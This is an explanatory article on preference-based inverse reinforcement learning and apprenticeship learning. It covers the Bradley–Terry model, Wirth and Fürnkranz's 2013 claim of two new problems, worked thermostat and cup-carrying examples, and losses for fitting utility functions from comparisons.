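# Preference-based inverse reinforcement learning and preference-based apprenticeship learning

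## Rewards, demonstrations and comparisons

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act from comparisons. A person looks at two of the program's attempts at a task and picks the better one. After enough of these choices, the program should produce attempts that the person likes. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Christian Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz described two problems in this field as new. Preference-based inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the numerical evaluation behind the comparisons, and preference-based apprenticeship learning means using the comparisons to find a good way to behave. They took both names from older work on demonstrations, where a person performs the task and the program learns from the recording.

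People use comparisons when a reward is hard to specify and the task is hard to demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg, where it is unclear how to score the result from the robot's sensor readings. Movements are also hard to demonstrate when the robot has many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. Someone who can do neither can often still tell which of two attempts went better. The best-known use of comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters choose between two answers to the same prompt and training makes a language model more likely to give the kind of answer they chose. RLHF became famous with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one part of a longer series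 of training stages.

### The decision process, with and without a reward

In reinforcement learning, the world is in some state at each step, the program takes an action, and the world moves to a new state, often partly by chance. Lambert uses a thermostat as the simplest example. The state is the temperature of the room, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the room then warms or cools according to physics that the thermostat does not control. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "On below 70°F, otherwise off" is a policy in which every probability is 0 or 1. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is an alternating sequence of states and actions such as 65°F, on, 67°F, on, 70°F, off. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probability of every action under the policy and of every change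 of state under the physics.

A reward function supplies a number for each step. Lambert's thermostat earns 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of these numbers over a trajectory, usually with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that shrinks the later ones:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, three comfortable steps in a row are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, while a comfortable step ten steps from now adds only about 0.35. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the task never ends. Because chance affects the outcome, a policy is judged by its expected return, the average return over all the trajectories it might produce. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that maximizes this average.

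The whole set-up is called a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor, a distribution over starting states and a reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses MDP\R to denote an MDP without its reward function. Removing the reward function from the thermostat example leaves the physics unchanged, but there is no longer any reason to prefer 70°F to 40°F. All policies are then equally good until someone supplies outside information.

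Abbeel and Ng did so because they could drive competently but did not believe that they could write down the weights in a reward function for driving. A driver on a highway trades off the distance to the car in front, the curb, pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight liking for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often, and a reward function needs an exact weight for each of these. A lecture in McGill University's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning. Learning Decisions from Preferences* describes a similar problem at a hydroelectric complex with three turbines. The operators wanted as much power as possible, enough flow for fish to pass, steady turbine speeds in weeks 43 to 45 so that the fish could spawn, and a minimum of water in the second reservoir. The researchers spent a long time crafting rewards and ended up using a randomized search over policies.

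### Learning from demonstrations

One source of outside information is an expert who performs the task. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's formulation in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal, so no other policy may have a higher expected return than the expert's under a candidate reward function. Many reward functions meet this condition, including one that is zero everywhere, so a method needs another criterion for choosing among them.

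Apprenticeship learning, by contrast, produces a policy, and it succeeds if that policy does about as well as the expert under the expert's own, unknown reward. Abbeel and Ng used inverse reinforcement learning to achieve this. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as "has just collided" or "is in the middle lane". A policy's expected return is then the weighted sum of its feature totals, where each total is how much of that feature the policy produces on average, with later steps discounted as before. Two policies with nearly the same totals therefore have nearly the same return whatever the weights are, provided the weights are bounded. This means the program can do about as well as the expert by matching the expert's totals, without knowing the expert's weights.

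The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. This is the inverse reinforcement learning step, and the weights are a guess at the expert's reward. The algorithm then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and searches for weights again. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a small margin over every policy on the list. At least one of those policies is then within that margin of the expert under the true reward, and a designer can look through the list and pick one.

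To test this, one of the two authors drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many other cars as possible. As far as one could judge by watching, the learned policies reproduced every style. The weights looked sensible too, with a collision weighted about −0.08 in the careful style and +0.23 in the style that aimed for other cars. But Abbeel and Ng say explicitly that their guarantee covers the policy and not the weights, so the reward that the algorithm used may be quite unlike the driver's.

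A program can also learn from an expert without inferring a reward. Most earlier methods of apprenticeship learning used behavioural cloning, which treats each of the expert's choices as a correct answer and learns a direct mapping from states to actions, much as one would train a program to label photographs. Wirth and Fürnkranz likewise say that apprenticeship learning usually, but not always, uses inverse reinforcement learning. According to the McGill University lecture, copying suits a simple policy, while inferring a reward is better when the reward is simpler than the policy or when the transitions might change later. Abbeel and Ng's other experiment fits this rule. On a 128 by 128 grid with rewards in only a few regions, their algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations than the copying methods to perform nearly as well as the expert.

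With either route, all the trajectories come from the expert. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, conclude that such methods cannot obtain feedback on new trajectories and so cannot improve on the demonstrations. They seem right about the feedback, since nobody is there to judge the program when it tries something the expert never did. But saying that the methods cannot improve on the demonstrations is a little too strong, because Abbeel and Ng's guarantee does not rule out a policy that does better than the expert.

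### What a comparison records

In preference-based reinforcement learning the program usually generates the trajectories, bad ones included, and the person only judges them. A comparison is one item of such data. Wirth and Fürnkranz define its possible outcomes from a single relation, "at least as good as", which may or may not hold in each direction between trajectories A and B:

| A at least as good as B? | B at least as good as A? | Outcome |
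|---|---|---|
| yes | no | A strictly preferred |
| no | yes | B strictly preferred |
| yes | yes | indifferent |
| no | no | incomparable |

Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse. A person who is indifferent between two trajectories has compared them and judged them equally good. Two trajectories are incomparable when the person can neither rank them nor call them equal, typically because several criteria are involved. For example, one delivery route may be faster and the other safer, and the person may not know how much extra time the added safety is worth. Incomparability cannot occur if the value of every trajectory is a single number, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. When it does occur, there may be no single best trajectory, only a set of trajectories that no other trajectory beats.

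In practice the fourth outcome, "cannot say", tends to drop out of the data. Christiano and colleagues showed raters two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and let them choose a clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. A choice put all the weight on the chosen clip, a tie put half on each, and pairs that the rater could not compare were discarded. *RENEW* (2026), which uses preferences to improve a learned model of an environment, still uses this coding. It records each comparison as 0, 1 or 0.5, with 0.5 for a tie and no code for "cannot say". Some data collection for language models also removes the tie. Lambert describes an eight-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other and has no midpoint, so the rater has to lean one way. Developers then reduced these ratings to a choice between two answers.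 This is convenient, but the discarded pairs are the ones that would show where a single number fails to fit the person's judgement.

People can also compare states or actions, and both kinds of judgement can be written as preferences between trajectories if a trajectory can be as short as one step. This is easier for actions. For example, "at 65°F, heater on is better than heater off" becomes a preference for the one-step trajectory (65°F, on) over (65°F, off). RLHF for language models has nearly this form, with the prompt as the state and each complete answer as a single action.

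Preferences between states are harder to interpret, because a state doesn't specify an action. In 2013 Wirth and Fürnkranz proposed that preferring state s₁ to state s₂ means preferring s₁ with any action to s₂ with any action. If two actions are available in each state, one preference between states therefore implies four comparisons. The 2017 survey uses a weaker rule, in which only the best action in s₁ has to be better than every action in s₂. In chess, suppose that one position is winning if White finds the right move and lost otherwise, and that another is a dead draw. A good player prefers the first. The 2013 rule then implies that even a blunder in the first position is better than any move in the second, which is false. The 2017 rule correctly implies only that the winning move is better than any move in the second, but it assumes that someone knows which action is best.

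The three kinds of comparison also divide the work differently between the person and the program. To compare two actions or two states properly, a person has to foresee where each will lead. Wirth and colleagues consider whole trajectories the easiest to judge because the outcome is visible. Trajectory comparisons make the program's job harder, though, because it must work out which of the many steps made one trajectory better. They are the most common kind in the literature, according to *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024).

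### From comparisons to numbers: the Bradley–Terry model

Inferring numerical values from comparisons requires an assumption about how those values determine the person's answers. Let U be a utility function that gives each trajectory a value meant to capture the person's evaluation. Wirth and colleagues call this a utility function rather than a reward function because the estimate can change as more comparisons arrive, whereas the reward in an ordinary decision process is fixed. The crudest assumption is that the person always picks the trajectory with the higher utility. But people make mistakes and contradict themselves, and under this assumption a single mistake would rule out the correct utility function.

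The usual remedy is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which makes the choice a matter of probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(U(A)) / (exp(U(A)) + exp(U(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B))))

The second form shows that the probability depends only on the difference in utility, so adding 100 to every utility changes nothing. If A is worth 1 more than B, the probability of preferring A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 1 / 1.368, or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives about 88%, and 3 gives about 95%. Each extra unit of utility multiplies the odds in favour of A by e, or about 2.7, so the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in utility. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

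A learning program is given the recorded answers and uses the formula to look for the utilities that make them as probable as possible. The standard penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer. If the current estimate of A's utility is 1 higher than that of B's, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. In the second case, the program moves the two utilities closer together. A tie counts as half of each answer, so the penalty is smallest when the utilities are equal.

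Christiano and colleagues applied this to clips by defining a clip's utility as the undiscounted sum of its steps' estimated rewards. They also assumed that 10% of answers are random, with either clip equally likely to be chosen. Under the plain model, raters almost never err when the difference in utility is very large, but real raters sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. With this change, the predicted probability never rises above 95%, and a difference of 1 gives about 71% instead of 73%.

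## The 2013 argument that only two problems are new

Wirth and Fürnkranz made their claim about two new problems near the end of their survey, in a short section on how preference-based reinforcement learning relates to neighbouring fields. They place it between ordinary reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning. They call a problem "new" if existing methods from those fields cannot solve it, not if nobody has tried, since their survey describes five algorithms that learn from comparisons.

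### The Preference Problem Cycle

Wirth and Fürnkranz start their argument from a loop they call the Preference Problem Cycle. Each step's output is the next step's input, and every step can also use the decision process minus its reward function.

1. A sampling policy produces some trajectories.
2. A person compares them.
3. The program infers a utility function from the comparisons, or goes straight to a policy.
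4. If it has a utility function, it uses reinforcement learning to find a policy with high utility.
5. The new policy produces more trajectories, and the loop starts again.

In a version of the thermostat example with no reward function, the person likes about 70°F. The first policy switches the heater on and off at random. One run ends at 60°F and another at 68°F, and the person prefers the warmer one. After a few comparisons like this, the program infers that warmer is better, and reinforcement learning produces a policy that never turns the heater off. The next runs end at 80°F and 85°F. The person prefers the cooler one, so the program has to revise its utility function, and the next policy should do better.

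Wirth and Fürnkranz point out that a demonstration is an implicit preference for the expert's trajectory over all others. On that reading, inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning are already preference-based methods, but they lack a sampling policy because the expert supplies the trajectories.

### The argument, and why its wording matters

According to Wirth and Fürnkranz, every publication they knew of tried to solve all the subtasks of the cycle at once, which they thought unnecessary. A researcher could work on one step and borrow the rest. Laid out as premises, their argument runs roughly as follows:

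- The cycle divides into modules, so that one can solve each subtask separately.
- Ordinary reinforcement learning can find a good policy once it has a reward function.
- Methods for sampling useful trajectories already exist, although they "can probably be improved" for learning from preferences.
- The comparisons come from "some kind of oracle", meaning a source that simply returns an answer, so this step needs no algorithm.

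Only the inference from comparisons is left. It is preference-based inverse reinforcement learning when its output is a utility function, and preference-based apprenticeship learning when its output is a policy.

Read strictly, though, these premises seem to leave only one new problem. If a program can infer a utility function from comparisons, and reinforcement learning can turn that function into a policy, the program can already get from comparisons to a policy. A separate method for finding policies is worth having only if going through a utility function works badly. It might, because fitting the function introduces its own errors and a single number per trajectory cannot show that two trajectories are incomparable. Wirth and Fürnkranz don't give this reason for listing two problems, but it is probably the best one available.

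The two problems also overlap, as Wirth and Fürnkranz's classification of existing methods shows. They write that relation-based methods, which rank policies by comparing their trajectories without giving any policy a numerical value, "are an instance of" preference-based apprenticeship learning. Of methods that infer a utility function from the comparisons, they write only that this "can be seen as" preference-based inverse reinforcement learning.

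"An instance of" means that every relation-based method is a case of preference-based apprenticeship learning, but there can be other cases, such as preference-based policy learning, an algorithm for robots by Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag. It fits a utility function to the comparisons and then searches for a policy that scores highly on this function, with a bonus for trying something different. The whole procedure is preference-based apprenticeship learning because it learns a policy from comparisons, even though its first half is preference-based inverse reinforcement learning. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has the same structure, with demonstrations in place of comparisons. Most apprenticeship learning works this way, so it would be odd for a definition of the preference-based version to exclude it.

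The weaker wording "can be seen as" is justified, because a utility function learned from comparisons is similar to a reward function but not always the same. Standard inverse reinforcement learning produces a reward for each step of behaviour. A utility function learned from comparisons may instead score a whole trajectory, or estimate how well things will go from a given state onwards, as an evaluation of a chess position does.

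### Can the steps be separated?

The premise about modules holds up well when there is no loop. In *OPAL*, Shin and Brown (2021) ran the steps in sequence, starting from a fixed dataset of old trajectories. They obtained comparisons between pieces of these trajectories, fitted a reward function using the Bradley–Terry model, and then used it in offline reinforcement learning, which finds a policy from stored data without acting in the environment. The policy had no influence on which trajectories were available for comparison. This approach is safer for uses such as a hospital robot, which shouldn't adapt to different patients by trial and error. The resulting policies matched or came close to those trained on the true reward. In most tests, a program made the comparisons and always chose the trajectory with the higher true return, so the results provide little evidence about how the method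 copes with human error.

Because the reward module was separate, Shin and Brown could also test what happens without it. They replaced every reward in a set of standard benchmark datasets with zero and ran four common offline algorithms. When the data contained only expert behaviour, this often made little difference. On one simulated running task, the best of the four algorithms still scored 94, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result with true rewards scores 100. Shin and Brown's explanation is that many offline algorithms resemble behavioural cloning, so they copy the expert whatever the rewards are. But in a medium-sized maze with more varied data, all four algorithms did worse than a random policy. A good policy is therefore weak evidence that the reward behind it was right, because preference-based apprenticeship learning can succeed even when the inverse reinforcement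 learning inside it contributes almost nothing.

The steps are harder to separate once they form a loop. The policy determines which trajectories the person can compare, the comparisons shape the utility function, and the utility function determines the next policy. In the thermostat example, the first comparisons included nothing warmer than 68°F, so it was impossible to infer from them that 85°F is too hot. The person first had to see a hot room, which required a policy that overheated it.

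A chess experiment in Wirth's (2017) doctoral thesis, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, shows how much the choice of training data matters. Human annotators of published chess games often use symbols to grade positions, from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black. Two positions in the same game with different grades give one comparison. The experiment used about five million such comparisons to learn the weights for a chess program's evaluation of positions. The program played worse with the learned evaluation than with its original, hand-tuned one. The learned evaluation also badly undervalued material, giving the difference in pieces a weight of 0.13 on a scale where the original weight was 1.

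Wirth suspected that the annotators' choice of positions was the cause. People comment on interesting positions, where the outcome is unclear, and rarely on ones where one side is a queen down. Wirth therefore took positions that annotators had marked as decided and removed another piece from the losing side, which created comparisons with an obvious answer. The weight on material rose to 0.34 and the program played better.

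However, a later test complicated this explanation. When Wirth deleted every comparison that conflicted with the original evaluation, the learning method recovered that evaluation even from a random tenth of the remaining data. The annotated positions therefore contained the necessary information, and the main obstacle was noise. But the amount of noise depended on which positions people compared. Human comparisons agreed with the original evaluation about 61% of the time for neighbouring grades in the middle of the scale, and 83% of the time when one position was decisive for White and the other for Black. Comparisons between close positions are thus less reliable. In the Preference Problem Cycle, the sampling policy determines how close the trajectories are, so it affects the quality of the data even if the same person judges them all.

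### Does ordinary reinforcement learning do the rest?

Within a single pass through the cycle, reinforcement learning can mostly be separated from learning the preferences. Wirth notes that this is possible if the utility function assigns a value to each step, as a reward function does. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then search for a policy.

But a learned utility function can change during the cycle and reverse the ranking of two policies, which does not happen with an ordinary reward. Suppose policy X has an estimated utility of 5 and policy Y has 3. The program discards Y and works on improving X. Then a new comparison changes the estimates to 2 for X and 4 for Y. The program has been improving the wrong policy, and its past measurements of progress are no longer valid because they used the old utilities.

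According to Wirth, earlier algorithms either ignored the problem or ran several rounds of policy improvement after each change in the utility function, which takes many more trajectories or a model of the environment. The thesis proposes re-scoring all previous policies whenever the utility function changes and continuing from the one that now scores best. This improved the results in its experiments. So this premise needs a fairly small correction, and the corrected version still relies mainly on existing methods.

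### Is sampling already solved?

The premise about sampling is the weakest of the four. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program explores to find out how the environment responds and where the rewards are, and it gets a reward at every step without asking. A program that learns from comparisons has to find out both how the environment responds and what the person wants, and it can learn what the person wants only by asking. For example, a robot could explore an entire building without learning whether its owner prefers a quiet robot or a fast one.

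The two kinds of exploration also require different resources. Trajectories are often easy to generate, especially in simulation, whereas each comparison takes a person's time. A program should therefore generate many trajectories and show the person only a few well-chosen pairs.

In 2013 Wirth and Fürnkranz wrote that sampling mainly meant balancing exploration against exploitation, a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, and that one could also treat it as active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that a person should label. Both fields already existed, but in 2017 Wirth and colleagues judged that researchers had not yet dealt satisfactorily with exploration of the preference space, meaning the range of things the person might want. Most of the algorithms in their survey explored the environment with some randomness and assumed that this would also reveal enough about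 the person. A few explicitly tried to reduce uncertainty about the person's preferences, but nobody had compared their methods exhaustively, and there was no principled way to combine these methods with exploration of the environment.

The conclusion of the 2017 survey is even harder to reconcile with the 2013 claim. Wirth and colleagues mention the "novel problems" that preference-based feedback introduces, and the foremost is the need for efficient ways to explore the preference space, which is neither of the two problems from 2013. The 2013 survey did say that existing sampling methods could probably be improved, but that is a much weaker claim than naming sampling as the field's main need.

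However, Wirth found in the thesis that controlled random exploration was enough in four small test domains, provided that the program had a good criterion for selecting which pair to show the person. This suggests that the elaborate methods for exploring both unknowns at once may be unnecessary. The problem remains, though, because much now depends on the selection criterion, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't need. It would have been more accurate to say in 2013 that there were two new problems of inference and a third problem of choosing what to compare.

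### What changed in the 2017 survey

In 2013 Wirth and Fürnkranz sorted algorithms by how they get from preferences between trajectories to preferences between policies. Value-based algorithms do it through a numerical utility, and relation-based algorithms do it without one. The 2017 survey builds on the earlier one, but Wirth and colleagues sort algorithms by what they learn from the comparisons, which can be a policy, a preference model or a utility function. A preference model predicts which of two options the person would prefer without giving either of them a value. The five algorithms from 2013 moved as follows:

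| Algorithm | Group in 2013 | Group in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-based policy iteration | value-based | preference model |
| A 2013 extension of it that uses each comparison for several states | value-based | preference model |
| Preference-based policy learning | value-based | utility function |
| Preference-based evolutionary direct policy search | relation-based | policy |
| Bayesian learning from trajectory preference queries | relation-based | policy |

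Preference-based policy iteration, which Fürnkranz and three colleagues published in 2012, shows why the old grouping was awkward. In each round, the algorithm picks some states and tries the available actions in each, following the current policy afterwards. If the trajectory starting with action a is preferable to the one starting with action b, the algorithm records that a is better than b in that state. It then trains a set of classifiers to predict these results in other states and counts each prediction as a vote. The new policy chooses the action with the most votes.

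Suppose a thermostat can heat, cool or do nothing. If the classifiers predict that, in some state, heating beats both alternatives and doing nothing beats cooling, then heating gets two votes, doing nothing gets one, and cooling gets none. The votes rank the actions but don't show how much better heating is. The predictions can also form a cycle in which heating beats cooling, cooling beats doing nothing, and doing nothing beats heating. Each action then gets one vote. No utility function could reproduce these predictions, because heating would need a higher utility than itself.

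In 2013 Wirth and Fürnkranz nevertheless counted this as a relative utility, equal to 1 if the first action has the higher long-run value and 0 otherwise. In 2017 Wirth and colleagues called practically the same thing a model of the preference relation, a label that fits the unchanged algorithm better.

This third group doesn't fit neatly under either of the two names from 2013. Learning a preference model leads to a policy, so it counts as preference-based apprenticeship learning in the broad sense, but the algorithm neither infers a utility for trajectories nor ranks whole policies directly. The 2017 survey does not organize the methods by the two names, and so drops the suggestion that they cover the field. It keeps the useful half of the 2013 analogy by treating inverse reinforcement learning as a related setting, and Wirth and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning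 methods would work on comparisons after some adaptation.

The overview in the 2017 survey has 15 entries, some of which combine several papers by the same researchers. Under the new grouping, eleven learn a utility function, two learn a preference model and two learn a policy directly. Several work from a fixed set of comparisons and skip the sampling step, including a chess project that Wirth and Fürnkranz published in 2012. So they were probably overstating when they wrote in 2013 that all known publications tried to solve the entire cycle, although they may not have counted such projects as preference-based reinforcement learning at the time.

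### How other researchers use the names

Neither name became a fixed technical term, and similar ones were already in use before 2013. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) described inverse reinforcement learning as a way to find out an agent's preferences. However, their method inferred preferences from the agent's observed behaviour, whereas preference-based inverse reinforcement learning uses stated preferences as data.

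Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012), in *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control*, came much closer. They wanted to learn a reward function for a conversational program from dialogues that people had rated. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats all its training examples as equally good, so it doesn't use ratings. They therefore turned the ratings into pairwise preferences and estimated the reward function from those. This is preference-based inverse reinforcement learning under a slightly different name, a year before Wirth and Fürnkranz listed it as a new problem.

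The term "preference-based apprenticeship learning" has been used more loosely. Shin and Brown's "OPAL" stands for "Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning", although it infers a reward function first. The name is correct if apprenticeship learning means finding a policy by any route. But Shin and Brown also apply "preference-based apprenticeship learning" to earlier work in general, citing both the 2017 survey and the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, which makes it another name for the whole field. A later paper on the same approach, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), uses "preference-based reward learning" in the corresponding sentence but still describes its own method as offline apprenticeship learning.

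Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote of "Preference-based (inverse) Reinforcement Learning", bracketing the word that is supposed to distinguish preference-based inverse reinforcement learning from preference-based reinforcement learning. They aim to learn how much weight different people give to different values, for instance when choosing a route through a road network. They regard some preference-based methods as an alternative to classical inverse reinforcement learning because both produce a reward function and only the data differ.

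## Why learning a utility function from comparisons is inverse reinforcement learning

If only the data differ, a demonstration and a comparison should give a program the same kind of information about the reward. They do, and this is easiest to see when the utility is a weighted sum of feature totals, as in Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment. Let ψ(τ) be the list of feature totals of a trajectory τ, let w be the weights, and let w·ψ(τ) be the weighted sum. Each kind of data then puts a condition on the weights:

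| What the person does | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|
| demonstrates τ | w·ψ(τ) ≥ w·ψ(τ′) for every other trajectory τ′ |
| prefers τ to τ′ | w·ψ(τ) ≥ w·ψ(τ′) for that one τ′ |

Both rows contain the same inequality. A demonstration implies many such inequalities, while a comparison gives only one. This is what Wirth and Fürnkranz meant in 2013 when they described demonstrations as implicit preferences.

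Three years later, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) turned the remark into an algorithm in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They started from Ng and Russell's condition that the expert's policy must have a higher expected return than every other policy, and changed it to require that the trajectory a person preferred have a higher return than the one the person rejected. They called the result preference-based inverse reinforcement learning. Trajectories are also easier to work with, because a program can add up a single trajectory's feature totals from the recording. A policy's feature totals are averages, so computing them requires some knowledge of how the environment responds.

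The table's first row slightly overstates what a demonstration implies, though, because it holds exactly only when chance plays no part. An optimal policy has the best return on average, but bad luck can spoil any single run. If someone bumps into a robot on the best route and its coffee spills, that run is worse than a run with no spill along another route. When chance matters, the row has to be stated for policies rather than single runs, as Ng and Russell did. Comparisons don't have this problem, because the person judges both runs as they turned out.

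### A robot carrying a cup

Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup across a building and can take one of three routes. Each route has a total for speed and a total for spills. Let a be the value of one unit of speed and b the penalty for one spill.

| Route | Speed | Spills | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3a − b |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2a |
| C | 1 | 0 | a |

The owner demonstrates route B. For B to be at least as good as A, 2a must be at least 3a − b, so b ≥ a. For B to be at least as good as C, 2a must be at least a, so a ≥ 0. This means the owner doesn't dislike speed, and a spill is at least as bad as one unit of speed is good. Doubling both a and b would not change any ranking, so only their ratio matters. If the owner cares about speed at all, we can set a = 1, and b can be any number from 1 upwards.

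Now the robot asks the owner to compare A with C. If the owner prefers A, then 3 − b ≥ 1, so b lies between 1 and 2. If the owner prefers C, b is at least 2.

While route B is open, this answer makes no difference to the robot, since B is the best route whether b is 1.5 or 10. But if route B is closed, the robot has to choose between A and C. At b = 1.5, A is worth 1.5 and C is worth 1, so the robot should take A. At b = 10, A is worth −7, so it should take C. Both values of b are consistent with the demonstration, which ranked B above A and C but did not rank A against C, so the robot cannot tell which of the two to take. More generally, demonstrating one of n routes amounts to n − 1 comparisons with the same winner. It includes no comparisons between the losers, and the robot needs those when the winner is no longer available.

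A single comparison, however, gives much less information than a demonstration. From the owner's preference for A over C alone, the robot could infer only that b ≤ 2a, which allows for an owner who enjoys spills. We can measure the difference by treating each pair (a, b) as a direction on a compass. Any single comparison leaves half of the directions possible, while the demonstration of B leaves one eighth. Adding the preference for A over C to that demonstration leaves about one twentieth.

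### Choices from different sets of options

People make mistakes in demonstrations as well as in comparisons, so strict inequalities are too rigid for both. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single formula that covers the two cases. A person chooses an option c from a set of options, and the probability of each choice increases with its reward:

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / (the sum of exp(β·r(c′)) over all the options c′)

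r(c) is the reward of the whole trajectory c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. At β = 0 the choice is random. As β grows, the person picks the best trajectory almost every time, and the formula approaches the inequalities in the first table. The set contains the two trajectories on the screen for a comparison, and every trajectory the person could have performed for a demonstration. For a comparison with β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

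In the cup example with a = 1 and β = 1, a tolerant owner might have b = 1.5 and a careful owner b = 3. The tolerant owner demonstrates B with probability 51% and the careful owner with probability 67%, because A has lower utility for the careful owner. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence that the owner is careful, whereas under the strict inequalities it fitted both owners equally well. When they compare A with C, the tolerant owner chooses A 62% of the time and the careful owner 27%.

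The set can also be of intermediate size. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, judges a simulated robotic arm's attempts either in pairs or in larger groups. For groups, the paper fits the reward with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the judge picks the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. The probability of the ranking B, A, C is the probability of picking B from all three multiplied by the probability of picking A over C, so this ranking contains exactly the demonstration and the comparison from the cup example.

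Jeon and colleagues apply the formula to feedback that looks like neither a comparison nor a demonstration. For example, someone who switches a robot off is choosing between letting it carry on and having it stay where it is for the rest of the time. Switching it off is therefore a comparison between two trajectories, one of which the person never sees in full.

They also point out a danger that affects demonstrations more than comparisons. The program knows the options in a comparison because it chose them, but in a demonstration it has to guess which options the person had in mind. Suppose route A goes through a new corridor that the owner has never heard of, and the owner wouldn't much mind a spill (b = 0.5). A would be the best route for this owner, at 2.5 against 2 for B, but the owner demonstrates B because they don't know about A. A robot that assumes the owner knew all three routes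 concludes that b is at least 1 and avoids A from then on. More demonstrations would make it more confident in this mistake, while a single comparison between A and B would be evidence against it.

### Fitting the utility function

The inequalities alone don't determine a utility function. In the cup example they leave a whole range of weights, and when a person's answers contradict each other, no weights satisfy them all. A fitting method therefore gives each comparison a penalty, called a loss, and looks for the weights with the lowest total. Nearly all the losses in use depend only on d, the utility of the trajectory that the person preferred minus the utility of the other one. Four of them compare as follows, with a lower number being better:

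| Loss | d = −1 | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of errors | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranking support vector machine | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Borrowed from inverse reinforcement learning | 2 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

Counting errors is the most direct loss, but the count doesn't change when the weights move slightly, so a program can't use it to choose which way to move them. A near miss also adds as much to the count as a gross error. The other three losses avoid these problems in different ways.

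*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) uses the ranking support vector machine, a method that already existed for ranking search results. It requires the preferred trajectory to be worth at least 1 more than the other, penalizes any shortfall, and chooses the smallest weights among those that do equally well. If the penalty is large enough, the demonstration of B alone gives a = 1 and b = 2. Under these weights A and C are both worth 1, so the robot has no reason to choose one over the other when route B closes. Adding the preference for A over C changes the weights to a = 2 and b = 3, which makes A worth 3 and C worth 2.

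Akrour and colleagues wanted a method for robots that had no simulator and no outside measurement of their position, so they could not use features as convenient as speed and spills. Their program groups similar sensor and motor readings into clusters, and the features of an attempt are the fractions of time the robot spent in each cluster. The robot shows the expert an attempt, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the program fits the weights again. A cluster's weight can rise or fall during training, because a behavior such as following a wall may distinguish the better attempts early on and the worse ones later.

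They tested this on a simulated robot in a maze, with a rule that preferred attempts that came closer to the goal or reached it sooner. On average, the robot reached the goal after showing 39 attempts, compared with 140 when the rule compared every candidate directly and no utility function screened out the poor ones first. But when the program used the robot's 121 controller settings as features instead of its behaviour, it learned very little, and the utility function no longer reduced the number of attempts needed.

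Wirth and colleagues took the loss for their 2016 algorithm from Ng and Russell's work on inverse reinforcement learning. A comparison that comes out right lowers the loss by d, one that comes out wrong raises it by twice the shortfall, and every weight has to stay between −1 and 1. Standard linear programming software can find the best weights exactly. A weakness of this loss is that the reduction keeps growing with d, so a very large d on one comparison can offset getting another one wrong. In the cup example, the three preferences (B over A, B over C, and A over C) give a = b = 1, at which A and B tie. The limit on the weights stops b from rising any further.

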